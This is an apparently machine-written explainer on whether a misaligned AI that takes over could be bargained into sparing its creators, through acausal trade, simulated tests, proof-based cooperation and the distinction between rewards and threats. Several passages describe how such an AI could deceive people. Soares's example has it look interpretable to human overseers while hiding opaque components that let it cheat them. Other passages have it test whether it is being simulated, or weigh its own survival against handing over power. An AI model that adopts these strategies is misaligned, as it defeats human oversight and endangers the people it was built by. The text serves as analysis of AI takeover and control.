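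The members can escape this if their choices are correlated. If one AI's decision to spare its creators makes each of the others 10 percentage points more likely to do the same, *s* is about 0.1, which is enough in the 100-planet case. Under functional decision theory, the correlation has to come from a shared decision procedure. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer could share one despite their different goals, because they face the same choice. But an AI that worked out how it differed from the rest would again have a reason to cheat.

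### What humans can't see in an AI

Present-day humans are the weakest of the possible predictors, and Soares's 2022 argument is mostly about them. He anticipates the reply that people must be at least slightly better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones, and he accepts that they would approve aligned AIs more often than misaligned ones. But people could do that and still have no idea whether a particular misaligned AI would keep a bargain, and unless they can tell, that AI has no reason to keep it.

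An AI that intends to keep its word would benefit from making its mind easy to understand, so that people could see that intention. Soares thinks an AI would benefit even more from seeming easy to understand while planning to cheat. It could add a few components that humans find opaque. People would understand most of the mind, find it reassuring, and attribute the rest to ordinary complexity. An alien superintelligence would also understand the opaque components, which make the AI cooperate only with those who can read a password hidden in them ("potato" in Soares's example). The AI would cooperate with the alien and cheat the humans, who don't know there is a password.

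Soares expects that the AI could later study what the humans examined, or scan their brains, to confirm that they had missed it. To be sure that giving up a star was a waste, the AI would need the chance that it was wrong to be below 10^−24, his estimate of a star's share of the reachable resources. He thinks a superintelligence could probably reach that confidence if it spent a star's worth of resources on the question. An updateless AI, however, would use the probability that it had assigned before checking to the humans noticing, which might be far higher.

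He adds that people who could read an AI's mind well enough to trade with it would probably understand minds well enough to build an aligned one, and so would not need the trade.

### Better readers without the code

A civilization that solved alignment has its own superintelligence, which could presumably find the password. The alien in Soares's example cooperates anyway, because it cares only about how the AI treats the alien. An agent that cares about the AI's creators would see that this AI cheats anyone who can't read its mind, and would give it nothing, so the password doesn't help an AI deceive such agents. Soares also doubts that many agents would object to cheating the helpless, but that doubt concerns *m* and *R*.

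Some distant agents might be able to follow the AI's mind only if it lacked the extra components. An AI that hides its workings would lose those agents as trading partners, and Soares isn't sure how much obscurity would be worth that loss.

Even if present humans have this AI's code, they can't understand it. Successful civilizations in other worlds could, but most of them have never seen it. The exceptions are in branches that split off after the AI was complete, where people stopped it in time and kept a copy. Those people could eventually understand the AI that took over elsewhere. Soares replies that by the time anybody has exactly the right code, nearly all the branches that have it are doomed. Branches that split off earlier include more survivors, but those survivors built different AIs. Close relatives of a lost world can therefore have a high *s* but a very low *m*, and the reverse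 is true of more distant ones.

Aliens who share no history with humans would have to infer from general principles which species evolve, what AIs those species build and what the AIs do after taking over. However capable the aliens are, they may know only that an AI like this one is possible.

Matolcsi's proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* makes prediction easier in one respect, because it requires the AI to commit before it becomes much more intelligent or learns much more about the world. The distant agents who would reward it then have to predict only a young AI, using minds that have had far longer to develop.

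### Predicting by simulation

The most direct way to predict an AI is to run a copy of it in the relevant situation. But the AI's choice depends on what it expects the payers to do, so it may try to simulate them. Its simulation would have to include their simulation of the AI, and so on without end. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two programs that simulate each other get stuck this way.

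*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) describes a later repair by Oesterheld. Before each simulation, the program has a small probability of cooperating unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. Matolcsi estimated a roughly 50% chance that payers would need some kind of simulation to find out which AIs spare their creators. The alternative is to reason about the AI without running it.

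### Predicting by proof

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by switching to a different one while the others kept theirs. One example is two copies of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. The copies cooperate with each other, and a player who switched to a different program would meet defection and end up worse off. But adding even a comment to one of the programs ends the cooperation, because they are no longer exact copies.

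FairBot is more robust because it looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, not for a copy of itself. When two FairBots meet, both find such a proof and cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked, without giving hints, all got this case wrong at first.

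The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □*p* means "there is a proof of *p*", the theorem says that any system of arithmetic that can prove □*p* → *p* can also prove *p*. Here, *p* is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *p* had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making *p* true. This argument establishes □*p* → *p* from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem *p* has a proof, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

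Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with idealized agents that face no limit on proof length. Critch showed that their result also holds for programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters, provided *k* is large enough and the limit grows with the length of the opponent's code. The result applies to any two programs that cooperate if they find a proof within the limit that the other will cooperate, however different their code is.

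James Payor later found a simpler route to the same kind of cooperation, using a lemma with a six-line proof. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains it with a group of people, where *x* means that everyone in the group cooperates. Critch reads □*x* → *x* as meaning that the group is trustworthy, in that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. By Payor's lemma, if the group cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness, then it cooperates.

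1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, it remains true whatever else one assumes.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). By line 1, anyone with a proof of *x* can turn it into a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Line 4 now has a proof.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

*Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, describes the difference between Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma in terms of trust, meaning the belief that one's own belief in something is reliable. By Löb's theorem, an agent that has this trust already holds the belief. Payor's lemma requires a proof that the trust would make the belief true. The members of a group that cooperates because it trusts itself can supply that proof.

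### What the theorems assume

In these results, each program can read the other's code and has enough time to reason about it. The programs also need some common logic, but this requirement is mild. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other, as long as both can prove everything that some sufficiently strong system proves.

FairBot is also unsuited to this purpose because it checks only how the other program will treat FairBot. A payer built like it would reward an AI for treating the payer well, whatever the AI did to its creators. Programs can also check how an opponent treats others. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against a program that always defects. They prefer it to FairBot because it exploits programs that always cooperate.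 It still cooperates with FairBot, so it behaves much like the AI in Soares's account. Payers would have to check specifically that an AI spares creators who can't retaliate.

The need for readable code is harder to meet. Glass notes that proof-based cooperation has worked only for agents that researchers wrote in a special-purpose logic. He considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an opponent. In an open 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random. An AI that grew out of a trained neural network would be much harder to analyse than those entries. It could rebuild itself into something easier to prove things about, and the reward might give it a reason to. But the agents offering the reward would have to predict this from the original network.

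Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that have only a probability distribution over the opponents they might be facing. They prove that transparency is useless if each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. When players don't choose at random, the stable outcomes are then the same as if no player could read code, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

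Soares's password is an example of such a swap. If an AI could kill its creators without changing anything the payers can work out about it, the reward they offer can't depend on whether it does. Duclaux and colleagues give a similar example in which developers test a program on certain inputs and it could misbehave on all the others. But partial knowledge can still help, since cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma experiments increased as the programs learned more about each other.

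They also adapt FairBot to uncertainty. The new version adds up the probabilities of all the possible opponents that would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. This makes it exploitable. If a distant agent thought that 70% of the AIs fitting its evidence would spare their creators, and had set its threshold at 60%, it would again reward the whole class, including those that kill their creators.

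They also show that a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect loses to one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Payers who gave AIs the benefit of the doubt could be exploited in the same way.

The trade does not need proof, however, because a sensitivity of 0.09, or even 0.001, can be enough, and fallible judgment might provide that. Glass's own game replaces proof with judgment. Players write their strategies in plain language, and a language model reads both and decides whether one player shares with the other. Unlike a program that looks for exact copies, the model can recognize the same strategy in different words, but it sometimes misreads a strategy.

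Logicians have not yet worked out how far their results carry over to uncertain agents. According to LessWrong's page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, the lemma may extend to probabilities in a way that Löb's theorem does not. If it does, agents unsure about each other's code could cooperate by similar reasoning. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves one version and conjectures that others hold, but calls its theorem "very limited evidence" for the conjecture.

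### Guessing which AIs exist

Even if distant agents could predict any AI they thought of, they would still have to think of ones that actually exist. Soares argued that this would be almost impossible. He compared it to describing the particles of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has long since spread out. Describing a plausible arrangement is easy, but it is vastly harder to describe one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards, as the real arrangement would. Distant agents could likewise imagine endless plausible civilizations and AIs, almost none of which ever arose anywhere.

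He measured the distant agents' uncertainty in bits of entropy. Each bit beyond the variety that physics actually produces halves the share of their resources that goes to real AIs. He guessed that at least 50 extra bits would remain even after the agents used a star's worth of resources on the question, so about one part in 10^15 of what they gave would reach real AIs. If one branch in a billion survived and gave away everything, a real AI could expect slightly less than 10^−24 of a universe, which is below the value he assigned to a star. He thought 1,000 extra bits were quite possible, and in that case the agents could offer practically nothing.

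Matolcsi answered that the agents offering rewards only need to draw their simulated AIs from the same distribution as the real ones, for example by simulating how civilizations create AIs. In his example, a real AI wants paperclips, an AI in a simulation run by aliens wants corkscrews, and neither can tell whether it is real. Each knows that giving up a planet earns it ten planets if it is simulated and nothing if it is real. Matolcsi expects both to give up the planet, even though the aliens never modelled the real AI.

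Soares objected that the example leaves out all the other AIs the aliens might have simulated. If there are 2^*N* of them, the chance that the aliens chose this one is tiny, so an AI should be almost certain that it is real. Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant as the aliens about which civilizations physics produces. Details such as its planet's gravity and the number of eyes its creators have are as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so they shouldn't change its estimate of which it is in.

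A smaller case shows when this reply works. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible kinds of AI, but only ten actually arise, all equally often, and nobody can tell which ten. Those offering rewards divide them evenly among all 1,000 kinds. Before learning anything about itself, an AI would give its own kind a 1 in 100 chance of being among the ten. If its kind is among them, that kind accounts for a tenth of the lost worlds, so its expected share of those worlds is a thousandth. This equals its share of the rewards, so not knowing which kinds arise doesn't leave the AI worse off.

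But an AI that knows it is real also knows that its kind is one of the ten. Its kind then accounts for a tenth of the lost worlds but gets only a thousandth of the rewards, so its effective *m* is 100 times lower. Matolcsi's reply can therefore work only if the AI doubts that it is real, or is updateless and so would ignore this discovery.

Soares conceded the point while they were negotiating their bet, and called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that however uncertain the simulators are, their simulations run in branches that really exist and carry substantial weight. Simulators could also look for real species nearby that are about to launch a misaligned AI and use those AIs as their sample. Even if the simulators' guesses vary widely, AIs as a group end up controlling more by accepting the offer. Each AI should therefore accept it, provided that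 the simulations are convincing and that real and simulated AIs don't differ predictably in what they value.

A commenter then tried to revive it by imagining an ideal reasoner that considers every computable explanation of what it sees and gives more weight to simpler ones. Most of the histories that distant agents might simulate never happen, and the agents can run only a tiny fraction of them, so almost no real world would have an exact simulated double. The ideal reasoner could therefore conclude that it was in a real world. The commenter admitted that this depends on noticing differences between a very good simulation and a perfect one, which a limited mind can't do.

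Soares agreed that the entropy argument shows how hard it would be, even for another superintelligence, to fool a superintelligence about whether it is real. If payers can't fool it, he said, their purchasing power "drops dramatically", except where they can test real AIs near them. He didn't return to his original position, because he thought the remaining possibility came down to a sale to local aliens anyway. His concession therefore holds for AIs that can't tell whether they are real, but much of the original difficulty remains for those that can.

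### Whether the AI can predict the payers

The AI also has to predict whether civilizations in other worlds would reward it, though it will never meet them and can never check that they did. Its doubts lower *m*, which counts only the worlds that do reward it. In the 100-planet case, if the AI thinks that only a tenth of successful civilizations would reward it, *m* falls from 1/9 to 1/90, and the required sensitivity rises from 0.09 to 0.9.

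The AI's prediction task is in one way easier than that of the distant civilizations that would reward it. They have to know what this particular AI would do, but the AI's gain is the sum of their rewards, so it only needs to know how they behave on average. It can be wrong about almost every individual civilization and still estimate the total well.

In another way, the AI's task is harder. Matolcsi wants it to commit itself while it is young, which makes it easier to predict for the civilizations that would reward it. But the AI then has to predict those civilizations, which are far more advanced, when it is least able to. It couldn't simulate them in detail, and would have to rely on general arguments about what they want. Waiting until it was more capable would break his terms.

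Reasoning about averages also gives civilizations a way to avoid handing over planets. If the AI acts on how these civilizations behave in general, one of them can keep its planets without noticeably changing what any AI does. Each civilization then faces the same temptation as an AI in a class of 1,000, and the scheme again works only if the civilizations' choices are correlated or if they hand over planets for some other reason.

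Matolcsi believes that people's choices across the multiverse are correlated. He says that people who decide now to reward AIs that spare their creators, should they win, provide evidence that others will do the same. He published the proposal mainly to leave such evidence for an AI to find. Soares compared these people to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the fireman may reason slightly alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue.

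Matolcsi accepts the comparison for civilizations that split from ours long ago, but not for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today. He thinks their decisions to compensate the AI would be fairly strongly correlated with ours. The AI's evidence of how people treat inconvenient promises would help it predict those survivors, but it would have much less evidence about aliens.

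## Simulated tests and uncertainty about being in one

A civilization that can't predict what AIs in other worlds would do can build some of its own and watch them. In this version of the argument, humans who solved alignment simulate societies on the verge of building a superintelligence, let a misaligned AI take over inside the simulation, and reward it in the real world if it spares its simulated makers. An AI that takes over a real world then can't tell whether its world is real or a test. This is self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations you are in.

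Bostrom described this in *Superintelligence* as anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it as a way of limiting what an AI can do, along with boxing, which minimizes an AI's contact with the world. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* classes it as an incentive method, which leaves the AI's goals unchanged.

### How the test works

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives the fullest design. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over a planet. If computers can't manage that, the humans could set aside physical planets where life evolves and builds AI under a false sky, while tiny robots keep watch. An AI that takes over must meet the terms of Matolcsi's trade, including changing its own code so that it can never harm people. Once the humans' own superintelligence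 has checked that change, the humans reveal themselves and give the AI its promised planets. An AI that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

The AI must change its code before it becomes much smarter or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation. For Matolcsi, investigating includes building far more intelligent successors, colonizing space on a large scale, and running computations meant to strain the simulators' machines. If making the change last takes a long time, he wants the AI to take as long as it needs.

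Afterwards the AI is free to expand. If it is real, it will grow increasingly confident of that as it expands, since few simulators would simulate whole galaxies. By then it can no longer harm the people on Earth. Without the early commitment, the test would protect them only until the AI had worked out whether it was in a simulation.

### Why a causal reasoner might spare its makers

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) ignores rewards that its choice does not cause. But if the AI is in a test, sparing its makers does cause the reward, because the simulators give it after watching what the AI does and don't have to predict anything.

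Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in such a test, *R* the reward, and *c* what it gives up by sparing its makers if it is real. In the test it gives up nothing of value, assuming that it wants real planets and not simulated ones. So it spares them if

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With 10 planets offered for 1, this becomes 10*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose *p* is one half. Sparing is then worth 5 planets and killing is worth half a planet. Investigating first is also worth only half a planet, because the AI fails if it is in a test and takes the planet if it isn't. A CDT agent that understands the rules therefore has a reason to commit to sparing before it learns whether it is in a test.

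Matolcsi illustrates how high *p* might be. Suppose evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches, and in each of those branches runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI that knew nothing else should assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares argues that humans can't get better terms from the AI just by running more tests. In his example, humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there, so simulated copies outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. But the survivors have only one universe to divide among a trillion AIs, so the extra copies don't improve the offer to an AI that cares about the whole of reality. Soares withdrew his objection to the terms, but his point about counting copies holds whatever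 the terms are.

The table shows why, assuming that alignment succeeds in 10% of worlds, that each successful world divides a fixed reward equally among its tests, and that the AI gives up one planet if it is not in a simulation.

| Tests in each successful world | Chance that the AI is in a test | Expected gain from sparing, 20 planets in total | Expected gain from sparing, 5 planets in total | Expected cost of sparing |
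|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 planets | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 53% | 1.05 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The AI spares its makers in every row with 20 planets and kills them in every row with 5. Extra tests make it more likely that the AI is in one, but they reduce the reward for each test in the same proportion. If each successful world runs *n* tests and gives *r* planets for each, the odds of being in a test are *m* × *n* to 1, so the AI spares its makers if *m* × *n* × *r* > *c*. Since *n* × *r* is the total reward, this is the condition for acausal trade, *m* × *s* × *R* > *c*, with a sensitivity of 1. Simulation gives a CDT agent a reason to take part in the trade, but it doesn't reduce the number of planets required.

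The number of tests does matter to an AI that reasons more naively. It might ask which situation it is probably in and act as though it were certain. Such an AI would ignore a single test, when its chance of being in one is 10%, but comply if there were a thousand, when the chance is 99.1%, even if the reward were almost nothing. Matolcsi wants many tests because he doubts that the first AI to take over will be perfectly rational. Simulations should take few resources compared with the planets given as rewards, so giving ten planets in each of a million tests takes hardly more than giving ten million in one, and it might persuade AIs that dismiss acausal trade.

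Soares replied that if the plan depends on the AI making one particular mistake, the hard part is getting an AI that reliably makes it. He saw no reason to think this would be easier than getting an aligned AI. Other commenters pointed out that anyone able to run simulations could exploit such an AI, and might end up with everything it owned. Matolcsi answered that a successful humanity may be the first simulator the AI thinks of, so people on Earth could get their concession before anyone else took the rest.

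Matolcsi himself explained the weakness of naive reasoning a few weeks later, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). The Solomonoff prior is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program consistent with past observations and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that some of these programs would contain agents who simulate our universe and alter the simulation to influence the predictions. Matolcsi thinks this is another case of anthropic capture and doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior.

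Matolcsi imagines humans asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight some aliens or give in to them. The humans would almost certainly win. But the oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at such a moment take little compute, so it is probably in one, and that the most likely simulators share the aliens' values. It expects them to show it a contented president if it recommends surrender, so it recommends surrender. Matolcsi argues that the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A real decision about the war affects far more of the universe than one in a brief simulation, so the real case should dominate even if it is improbable.

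He applies this to himself. He believes he was probably in a short simulation while writing the post, because simulators would be especially interested in people thinking about simulations. He still acts as if he were real, because his choices matter most if he is. An AI that reasoned like this would be much harder to influence with large numbers of tests that each take few resources, though it could still accept a reward worth more than a planet.

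If an AI only wants to survive, Matolcsi would offer it a chance of survival instead of planets. The AI is certain to survive the test if it hands power to a successor that is aligned with humanity and built to protect the old AI. It has a 50% chance if it merely spares people, and at most a 25% chance if it harms them unnecessarily. (Whether this last term is a threat is a separate question.) If the AI thinks it is 90% likely to be in a test, and would be safe in the real world as long as it kept power, its overall chance of survival is at most 32.5% if it kills people, 55% if it spares them, and at least 90% if it hands over power. After objections that others would make such an AI similar offers, Matolcsi agreed that this more ambitious bargain was less likely to work than he had thought.

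### Whether a real AI could tell

Everything so far assumes that a real AI can't rule out being in a test. It might run an enormous calculation to check whether simulators have enough computing power for it, but success wouldn't prove that the AI was real, because it doesn't know how much computing power exists outside a simulation or even whether the physics there is the same. Financial markets wouldn't prove it either, even though their prices depend on what millions of people do. A simulation that includes the traders produces the prices without having to fake them, and the AI has no other market to compare them with. Matolcsi adds that simulators could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thoughts. He considers it very unlikely that a young AI could become confident it was real.

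One commenter argued that an ideal reasoner would think it more likely that it was in reality than in a simulation, because reality is simpler to describe. Describing a simulated AI requires specifying an outer universe and then locating the simulation within it. Matolcsi answered that describing a real AI also requires locating the Earth within the real universe, and that locating a planet with a server on it doesn't require a longer description. Soares accepted this for simulators that could run only one possible simulation. For simulators choosing among a vast number of possible simulations, he relied on the entropy argument that he later partly gave up.

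The simulators' kindness could also help an AI tell whether it is in a test. Matolcsi insists that every being in the simulations should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the people in them to be actors from outside or to have no consciousness, and if neither is possible he would give them an afterlife. An AI that found its existence a constant misery could therefore infer that it was real, since humans like these would not have allowed it to exist in a test, and that it was free to kill everyone. He accepts this gap in the scheme because closing it would mean creating miserable AIs. An AI also may not create a miserable creature to see whether anyone intervenes, because that would count as investigating.

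An AI might also conclude that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment, so nobody like them could be running a test. To prevent this, Matolcsi suggests simulating civilizations less competent than ours, in universes much smaller than the simulators' own. A real AI would then have to consider that a more capable civilization, in a far richer universe than the one it sees, might be simulating it. The simulators could also tamper with a simulated AI's estimate of humanity's chances, so that no AI could trust its own estimate, though he isn't sure that would be ethical.

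A commenter objected that these measures would affect only AIs that followed CDT or a cruder theory. Matolcsi replied that the measures amount to an insurance pool like Greenblatt's, in which larger universes also rescue smaller ones. A civilization that learned it was in the largest universe could not hope for rescue from a larger one, so from then on it would contribute only out of charity.

None of this helps if the AI dismisses arguments about simulations. Matolcsi notes that some people are shrewd about politics and deception but would never act on such an argument, and an AI could be like them. He guesses that such an AI would be less likely to succeed in taking over, but he still considers this one of the most serious objections. Other commenters thought it was a mistake to assume that an AI would be confused about simulations in the same way humans are.

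### If the AI runs simulations of its own

One commenter wrote that "two can play this game," since an AI that has won can also simulate young AIs. If AIs nearly always win, they have far more resources for this than humanity does. Suppose humans succeed in 10% of worlds and run a million tests in each. If the AIs in the other 90% each ran 1.2 million simulations, a young AI's chance of being in a human test would fall to about 8.5%, which is below 1/11.

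The young AI should still spare its makers. The threshold of 1/11 assumes that an AI outside the test is real and has a planet to lose. In this example, nearly all the AIs outside the human tests are in other simulations, where they lose nothing by sparing people. The chance of being real is less than one in a million, so the expected loss from sparing people is under a millionth of a planet, while the expected gain is 0.85 planets. The winning AI would have to reward simulated AIs for killing, and Matolcsi points out that these rewards would take more of its resources than the computing would. It would have to offer more than people who might give up many planets to save one.

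An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible also seems to have little reason to run the simulations. If the humans offer it more than the planet is worth, it gets more paperclips across all worlds when its younger self accepts. If they offer less, its younger self has reason to refuse anyway. A CDT agent that has already won can't change what its younger self did, so it has no reason to run them.

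Matolcsi worried that an AI that wants only to survive could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own early life, and grant every copy eternal life. An AI unsure which copy it was could then feel safe without handing over power to humans. He didn't know how to assess this strategy, but he thought such an AI would still spare people, because doing so would take very few of its resources and improve its chances of survival if humans were running the test.

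The commenter doubted there would be an arms race in any case, and compared the situation to two people negotiating over a pie. If one would almost certainly win a fight for it, the other can expect only a small share, proportional to their chance of winning, and simulating the stronger one many times doesn't increase that share. The commenter couldn't say whether humanity's share would keep people alive for an hour or a billion years. Another commenter replied that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough.

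### Simulators who want something else

Agents other than humans who solved alignment might also simulate a young AI. If the AI has no idea who might be simulating it, it has no more reason to expect a reward for kindness than for cruelty.

Simulators with opposite wishes partly cancel out. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the AI is in a test that rewards sparing its makers, and *p*₂ the chance that it is in a test that offers the same reward, *R*, for killing them. Let *c* be what the AI gives up by sparing them if it is real. It then spares them if (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *R* is greater than *c* times the chance that it is real. If that chance is 50%, *R* is 10 planets and *c* is one planet, *p*₁ has to exceed *p*₂ by more than 5 percentage points. Chances of 28% and 22% would be enough. Simulators who want something unrelated make no difference unless their wishes conflict with leaving people alone.

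The argument needs an imbalance in favour of kindness, though only a modest one. Matolcsi thinks the AI would consider who would bother to simulate Earth at this moment, and that Earth's descendants would be an obvious answer. Some of those would be unaligned AIs, but he thinks humans would have at least as good a reason to run the simulation. A commenter asked whether people should be kinder to crows, in case the descendants of intelligent crows were running a test. Matolcsi agreed that this gave people a little extra reason to treat animals well. But he doesn't expect future humans to simulate worlds where crows build an industrial civilization and then reward the crows for being good to baboons, so he doubts that crows would do the equivalent for us.

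The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* (2026) that the simulators' original purpose may not matter much. The present is an obvious period for acausal traders to study, because it comes just before civilization can make binding deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment or social science would reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they are willing to trade, and its owners could sell that information to neighbours who trade acausally.

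If Davidson is right, an AI's conduct could affect what it receives even in a simulation that nobody built as a test. But traders who want to know whether an AI keeps bargains don't necessarily want it to spare anyone, so this means more interested simulators, but not kinder ones. One reply was that people often produce information useful to others and never sell it. Another was that entertainers might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, which would make their results less informative.

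A more basic objection was that there are too many civilizations to simulate them all. Traders would have to rely on samples, which would bring back the temptation to collect rewards without giving any, and trade might collapse. Someone answered that if every civilization simulates a million others, each is also simulated about a million times, however many there are. Each could then reward only those it had seen rewarding others. This would remove the temptation if the simulations ran long enough to show who rewards others. The participants weren't sure, though, that civilizations could reach such an arrangement.

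### Tests in which logic itself seems different

An AI might prove that alignment is too hard for any species like ours, and so become certain that humans lose everywhere. Ordinary tests would then not influence it, because it would know that nobody was there to run them. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes editing the simulated mind instead. Simulators can't change logic, but they could make the mind overlook certain truths and accept certain falsehoods as proved. They could then persuade almost any agent that it was bound to rule its universe. In the post's example, a group of old women believe they have a mathematical proof that magic exists, and their mastery of it gives them complete power.

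The simulators watch how these rulers treat the weak. Kind rulers receive more resources in the real world, and cruel ones become ordinary citizens with no reward. If a ruler discovers a contradiction, the simulators rewind its thoughts and edit the discovery out. So a real AI with a proof that humans always lose would have to consider that somebody had tampered with the proof. Under the proposal, this possibility is very remote but might still make it worth spending a billionth of the universe on humans.

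One critic replied that a human plan to do something so odd, mainly to influence a superintelligence, is little evidence of what happens in the rest of reality. The critic also saw no reason why a powerful civilization without an alignment problem would run such tests. The proposer answered that any side fearing total defeat in some conflict might do so, and that nobody knows much about an outer universe. But that ignorance also weakens the case for kindness. The post suggests that the reward could be a googolplex times more paperclips, and with rewards that large, an equally remote possibility that the simulators prefer cruelty would matter just as much.

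Matolcsi made a related criticism in the comments. Any AI facing a simulated test has to guess whom its simulators want it to protect. They might want it to protect humans, octopuses, or even rocks, if the simulators are crystal people who hate to see rocks broken. An AI can normally narrow this down by reasoning about which civilizations are likely to exist, but one that doubts logic itself can't rely on that reasoning.

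The proposer answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since there are about 10^22 stars and room for everyone. Matolcsi thought there would be enough room for humans and mosquitoes, but not if one stretched the meaning of "agent" or included agents that don't exist yet. An AI that distrusts logic also has no grounds for preferring simple rules, so it can't favor "be kind to existing agents" for its simplicity. Nor can it assume that its simulators evolved, which is the usual reason for expecting few of them to enjoy torture.

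He would start with worlds much closer to ours, such as the branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT, and include stranger ones only after the closer ones had reached agreement. He agreed that trade between worlds with different logic was worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that it "basically won't work at all".

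## Rewards and threats

Matolcsi and Nelson both want simulators to treat an AI differently depending on whether it spares its makers, but Matolcsi speaks of rewards and Nelson spoke of punishment. The difference matters because some decision theorists expect a capable AI to accept rewards and ignore threats. However, the two are hard to tell apart. An AI that gets nothing after killing its makers has either missed a reward or suffered a penalty, depending on what it would have had otherwise.

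### Defining a threat

Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves a local market. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain threats. Suppose that leaving would cost Bob $400 and earn Alice $400, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000.

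| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ignores Bob | $0 | $0 |
| Bob gives in | +$400 | −$400 |
| Bob refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$1,000 |

*Extortion and trade negotiations* compares each outcome with a default. Here the default is called the baseline, and it is what the target would have had if the other party had ignored it. Alice's proposal is a threat if, relative to the baseline:

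1. Alice gains if Bob gives in.
2. Bob loses if he gives in.
3. Alice loses if she carries the threat out.
4. Bob loses if she carries it out, and by more than if he had given in.

The post calls cases like this "extortion" rather than "threats" because both sides in an ordinary negotiation also "threaten" to walk away. Walking away leaves the other party at the baseline, as does making an offer that the other party declines.

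The third condition excludes some demands that sound like threats. A landlord would rather evict a tenant who doesn't pay than let them stay for free, because he wants to rent the flat to someone who will pay. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* warned that anyone who ignored every "threat" would soon ignore their mortgage lender and lose the house.

People often disagree about the baseline. If a neighbour plays loud music because he enjoys it and asks $10 to turn it down, he is selling something. If he plays it only to be paid to stop, he is extorting money, because the listeners would have had silence if he had ignored them. The noise and the price are the same in both cases. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This is clearly blackmail if he followed them, but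 he may have caught them by chance while photographing something else. Or perhaps he lingers where couples meet without ever thinking about blackmail, but photographers who don't linger there can't make a living, so only those who do remain in business.

Philosophers have argued over such baselines since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* credits with setting the pattern for most later work. Two candidates are what usually happens and what the target is entitled to. They lead to different conclusions about a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, in which a drug dealer will stop selling to an addicted regular unless the customer assaults someone. The dealer's proposal is a threat compared with his usual sales, but only a refusal to sell compared with what he owes his customers.

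A different test, proposed in an online discussion, is based on reputation. You are facing extortion if you would be better off when others expect you to refuse, and a trade if you would be better off when they expect you to agree. Bob would be better off if Alice expected him to refuse. A customer would not be better off if a shop expected them to refuse to pay, because the shop would stop serving them. This test suits agents in separate worlds because they have no usual dealings with each other to use as a baseline.

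### Why an agent would refuse

An agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) asks what would happen if others predicted its policy. If Bob's policy is to give in and Alice knows it, she threatens him and he loses $400. If his policy is to refuse and she knows it, she leaves him alone, because threatening him could only lose her $100. CDT and EDT agents give in once they have been threatened, because losing $400 is better than losing $1,000, and Schwarz thinks they are right to do so.

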